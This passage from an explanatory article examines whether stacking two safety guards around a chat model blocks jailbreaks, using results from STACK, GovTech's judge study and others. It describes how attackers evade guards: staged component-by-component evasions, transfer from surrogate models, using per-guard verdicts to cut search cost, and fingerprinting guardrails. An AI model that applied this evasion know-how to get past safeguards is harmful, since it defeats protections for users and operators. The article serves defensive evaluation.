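Real attempts are not independent, because some requests are much easier to get through than others. In the extreme case, 2.4% of requests always get through and the rest never do, so rewording one request 100 times is no better than trying it once. The beta-binomial model is a standard way to describe trials that vary like this. With the correlation of 0.62 from Alotaibi and Ahmed's repeated runs, it would put the chance of success in 100 attempts at one request at about 9%, compared with 91% if attempts were independent. The correlation may be different for rare evasions, since their attack usually succeeded, but the 91% figure clearly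 depends heavily on the assumption of independence.

The 91% figure is closer for an attacker who would be satisfied with any one of 100 unrelated harmful answers, and the 9% figure is closer for one who needs a particular answer. Neither calculation accounts for attackers changing their approach after a failure and reusing whatever worked.

An operator can use blocked messages to identify attackers. With a joint evasion rate of 2.4% and independent attempts, an attacker would fail about 41 times on average before the first success. If the operator suspended accounts after five blocked messages, the attacker would have an 11% chance of getting something through first. At a joint evasion rate of 56%, the chance would be 98%. A second guard with low transfer therefore helps more when the operator acts on blocked messages, though a suspended attacker could try again from another account.

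### The price in false alarms

If each guard wrongly flags 2% of harmless messages, and the errors are independent, the pair blocks 1 − 0.98², or almost 4%, of them. Suppose the bank receives a million messages, 1,000 of them attacks, and 800 of the attacks evade the first guard. With a transfer rate of 3%, the second guard stops 776 of those 800 and blocks about 19,600 additional harmless messages, or 25 for each attack stopped. With a transfer rate of 70%, it stops only 240, and blocks about 82 additional harmless messages for each attack stopped.

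The bank could instead keep one guard and lower its threshold until it also refused 4% of harmless messages. That is a fairer baseline for judging the benefit of a second guard than the first guard at its old threshold.

In *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, Le, Goh and Tang (2026) of GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, tested detectors on 770 harmless messages from public-service chatbots and 159 attacks that GPT-4o had written and refined against such chatbots. They didn't test the either-flags rule, but we can use their precision and recall figures to work out how many attacks and harmless messages each guard flagged, and from those counts set limits on how many a pair would flag. The table pairs OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard with one other guard at a time.

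| Guards | False alarms | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard alone | 1.9% | 74% |
| with Meta's Prompt Guard | 4.8–6.8% | 74–89% |
| with Alibaba's Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 9.6–11.6% | 74–100% |
| with ProtectAI's detector | 17–19% | 74–100% |

Each of these additions at least doubles the false alarms, and none is certain to catch any more attacks. Prompt Guard could catch at most 25 of the 42 attacks that gpt-oss-safeguard missed. The false alarm rates would be lower in ordinary traffic, because Le and colleagues deliberately included harmless instructions that look like attacks. Still, if a flag from either guard counts, the pair will raise at least as many false alarms as the guard that raises more of them on its own.

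### A staged attack on a guarded system

In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) tested a complete guarded system against an attack that targets each of its parts. They protected the chat model Qwen3-14B with an input guard and an output guard, using the same model for both, and tried six different guard models. Two of the six were ordinary chat models prompted with instructions and examples to judge whether a text was harmful. They set the thresholds so that each system refused 15% of harmless queries, a rate they call impractically high for most uses, so the comparison favours the defender.

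They began with three existing attacks that don't adapt to any guard. The table shows the share of requests in ClearHarm, a set of requests with no innocent use, that got a harmful answer on at least one try.

| Guard model | Persuasive rewording (40 tries) | Rewriting inside an ordinary task (200 tries) | Random small changes (1,000 tries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 99% | 100% | 62% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 84% | 28% | 4% |
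| Llama Guard 3 | 77% | 42% | 3% |
| WildGuard | 64% | 100% | 4% |
| ShieldGemma | 13% | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen3, prompted with examples | 1% | 9% | 0% |
| Gemma 2, prompted with examples | 0% | 0% | 0% |

WildGuard and Llama Guard 4 have different weak points, which is the most favorable case for stacking. An attempt has to get past both guards, so the pair would have let through at most 64% of the requests in the first column and 28% in the second. ShieldGemma alone does better than that pair. It looked weak in Young's tests, but it wrongly flagged only 4% of harmless prompts there, and the stricter threshold here may explain much of the difference. Pairing two guards at these thresholds could also raise refusals of harmless queries to as much as 30%.

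The prompted Gemma 2 had stopped all three attacks on ClearHarm, so McKenzie and colleagues made it the main target of their own method. The method prepares separate evasions for the input guard, the protected model and the output guard, and combines them in one message. The researchers had query access and could see which component had blocked each message, and they got harmful answers to 71% of the requests.

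That figure comes from the best of four versions of the attack, and it counts a request as a success if any of 40 rewordings worked. The guards still provided some protection, since persuasive rewording alone had succeeded on 99% of requests with no guard. The success rate was lower with the guards partly because the components of the attack interfered with each other and made the protected model's answers less useful.

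In a second test, McKenzie and colleagues developed the evasions on a surrogate system (their "proxy") and then used them on the target. The attack succeeded on 33% of requests, again within 40 rewordings. The surrogate's guards ran on Alibaba's Qwen3 with a short instruction and no examples, and the researchers could see the guards' scores. The target's guards ran on Google's Gemma 2 with a longer instruction that included examples. The protected model was open to the same persuasive rewording as before, so only the guard evasions had to transfer.

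This is evidence of transfer between two vendors' models, although both were general chat models answering a yes-or-no question about harm. Purpose-built guards might differ more from each other. The 33% is a share of all the requests, not of the attacks that evaded the surrogate, so it can't be used in the formula for joint evasion. If every rewording had the same independent chance of working, 33% after 40 tries would mean about 1% per try.

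To save time, McKenzie and colleagues chose which evasions to use by checking them on the target's guards one at a time, so the test did involve some access to the target. They argue that an attacker could choose the same evasions by trying combinations on the whole system, but that would take more attempts, and the 33% doesn't account for those extra attempts. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) report the same two success rates in the peer-reviewed version, published at the AAAI conference.

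Compute for the attack cost about $1,000 with query access and about $30 with the surrogate, not counting the considerable cost of finding settings that worked. A component-by-component approach also exposed weaknesses in the safeguards of Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5. Anthropic and OpenAI fixed some of these weaknesses after hearing from the researchers.

McKenzie and colleagues recommend that defenders hide which component blocked a message. The protected model could write every refusal, so that a guard's refusal looks like any other. The system should also run all its checks even after one flags the message, because a quick refusal reveals that an early check blocked it.

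Transfer is harder to prevent. They advise vendors to restrict access to their guards by not releasing the weights or a closely related model, and by not offering a separate moderation service. A guard should also differ from the models an attacker would use as surrogates, for instance because its developer fine-tuned it on private data or started from an unreleased model. An output guard that checks the reply while the protected model generates it would also have stopped their transferred attack, though a user might then see the beginning of a harmful answer.

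An operator who relies on guards whose weights are public can fine-tune one on private examples. This may reduce the transfer of attacks more than adding a second public guard from another vendor would.

### When the attacker can reach both guards

The formula for joint evasion assumes the attacker prepared only for the first guard. An attacker who can query both guards, or inspect both as Leong did with two related classifiers, can keep changing an input until both pass it, so the transfer rate no longer matters.

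Seeing each guard's verdict separately helps an attacker a great deal. Suppose one variation in 1,000 evades the first guard and, independently, one in 1,000 evades the second. An attacker who learns only that the stack refused a message would need about a million tries, on average, to find a variation that evades both. With separate verdicts, the attacker could find a change that evades the first guard in about 1,000 tries, keep it, and then look for another that evades the second, for a total of about 2,000 tries. This assumes that the second change doesn't undo the first. The interference in McKenzie and colleagues' attack suggests that it sometimes would, so the reduction is probably smaller in practice.

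The bank's stack is vulnerable because anyone can download Llama Guard 4 and send text to OpenAI's moderation service, so an attacker can collect both verdicts without contacting the bank. Hiding which guard refused a message would therefore do little to help. If the bank replaced one guard with a model it had fine-tuned privately, the attacker would have to rely on transfer or learn from the bank's own refusals, where the bank could see repeated failures.

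Keeping the choice of guards secret may delay an attacker, but operators shouldn't count on it. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Peering Behind the Shield*, showed that an outsider can work out which of four downloadable guards a chatbot uses, even when different guards check its prompts and its replies. Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack*, trained a model to imitate the safety behaviour of three commercial chat systems from their responses, for less than $85 in fees.

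### Do combined models catch more?

Le and colleagues also examined whether several models judge prompts better together than alone. They used five general-purpose models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, each of which gave every prompt a score between 0 and 1. A mixture flags the prompt if

w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … > τ

where the s values are the models' scores, the w values are weights that add up to 1, and τ is a threshold. The researchers chose the weights and threshold on four-fifths of the prompts, measured F1 on the remaining fifth, and rotated until every prompt had served as a test.

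The gains from combining models were small and uncommon. The best single model, GPT-5.1, had an F1 of 0.880, and the highest score, 0.901, came from combining GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Four of the ten pairs did better than their stronger member, but only two of the ten groups of three did better than the best pair within them. Every group of four did worse than the best group of three within it.

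Combining models from different vendors did not reliably produce a good pair. The best pair, GPT-5.1 with GPT-5-mini, came from a single vendor, OpenAI, and scored 0.896. Of the eight pairs that combined two vendors, three scored higher than their stronger member and five scored lower. These differences are small. The improvement from 0.880 to 0.896 is about five fewer mistakes among 929 prompts, so another sample could easily change the ranking.

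Le and colleagues suggest that adding models often adds conflicting signals. When a mixture does worse than its best member on new prompts, over-fitting is another possible reason. A mixture can give a poor judge almost no weight, so the problem may be that the weights fit too closely to the prompts used to set them.

The result is limited evidence about an either-flags stack, because it comes from a mixture, where a confident "safe" from one model can cancel another's "unsafe". An either-flags stack always catches at least as many attacks as its better member, but it raises more false alarms. The attacks in this test also weren't tuned on any of the judges, so the scores don't measure transfer.

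*DualBreach* (2025) is mainly an attack paper, but it also proposes a defence that combines the verdicts of five guards using decision trees instead of a simple vote.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives a stronger reason to doubt that guards fail independently under attack. It checks four automated safety judges, including Llama Guard 3 and Aegis-Guard, against human ratings of whether attacked chat models' answers were harmful. When half the answers were harmful, the judges did little better than chance.

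The paper then checks each judge on the answers that all the others got wrong. If the judges failed independently, each would be as accurate on those answers as on any others. Instead, their errors overlapped heavily. Three of the judges were between 51% and 59% accurate overall, but only between 17% and 30% accurate on those answers.

Agreement between the judges didn't reliably indicate that they were right. For several of the harmful behaviours in the test, the judges agreed almost unanimously and still contradicted the human ratings. Their average scores weren't clearly related to the ratings either. If two guards both pass a message, the operator has some evidence that it is safe, but less than two independent checks would provide.

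Several features of the study probably make the overlap look worse than it would in live traffic. A fifth automated judge had already labelled every answer harmful, so the sample left out cases that judge had recognised as safe. Aegis-Guard is derived from Llama Guard, so two of the four judges are related. The errors also include harmless answers labelled harmful, which would be false alarms in a guard, so the figures aren't a joint evasion rate. An operator can still apply the study's method for checking overlap directly to guards.

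### A test that a deployer can run

An operator can't learn from published results how a particular pair of guards will perform at particular thresholds on its own traffic. It can measure this using harmful texts that both guards' policies prohibit, harmless messages from its own traffic, and several kinds of attack.

Some of the attacks should be held out, meaning nobody uses them to choose guards, adjust thresholds or train anything. Holding out whole types of attack is better than holding out a random sample of texts, because a guard can learn one family of strings and remain vulnerable to another, as Omni-Judge did. Once the operator uses the held-out attacks to choose between guards, those attacks no longer give an unbiased estimate, and the final measurement needs new ones.

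The operator then runs the full matrix of tests. It prepares attacks against each guard and tries every text on both, including the failed attacks, the original texts and randomly altered copies. It should also prepare attacks against the two guards together, and record each guard's verdict on each text so it can count the texts both missed. Suppose the bank obtains these results.

| Texts | Guard A misses | Guard B misses | Both miss |
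|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Randomly altered | 22% | 21% | 11% |
| Tuned on A | 80% | 28% | 24% |
| Tuned on B | 25% | 70% | 14% |
| Tuned on both | 60% | 55% | 45% |

The transfer rate is 24 ÷ 80, or 30%, from A to B and 14 ÷ 70, or 20%, from B to A. Random changes got hardly any more texts past both guards, so tuning accounts for most of the increase in the third row. The bank should plan around the row that matches the guards attackers can access. If only guard A is public, 24% of texts get past both guards. If both are public, 45% do, which is more than four times the rate for the original texts.

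Each rate needs to be measured on several hundred texts for small differences to be meaningful. Some texts also need more than one run, because Le and colleagues found that models could give different verdicts on the same prompt even with their randomness set to zero. The operator should get the vendor's permission before testing a hosted guard. *A Coin Flip for Safety* excluded proprietary chat models partly because sending them harmful queries often led to account suspensions.

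The operator can use the harmless messages to measure how many false alarms the second guard adds. These messages should include instructions that resemble attacks, as Le and colleagues' did, and a random sample of normal traffic. The operator can then adjust guard A so that it alone has the same false alarm rate as the pair, and check whether the pair still catches more attacks.

Texts that get past both guards should go on to the protected model, and people should read a sample of the answers, because an automated judge may count useless answers as successes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects for this by multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its "harmful" labels that people confirm. If a judge labels 50 of 100 answers harmful and people confirm 30 of them, the corrected rate is 30%. The correction does not account for harmful answers that the judge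 missed, so people should also check some that it labelled safe.

The operator should repeat the test whenever a guard, a threshold or the protected model changes. A vendor can update a hosted guard without the operator's involvement, so the operator should also run a small fixed set of texts through it on a schedule to detect changes. Each repeat of the test should include a new search for attacks, because attacks tuned on the previous version may fail on the new one even when a new search would succeed. ProtectAI's second detector, for example, caught most of the altered injections that the first had missed, but usually failed against word changes tuned on it directly.
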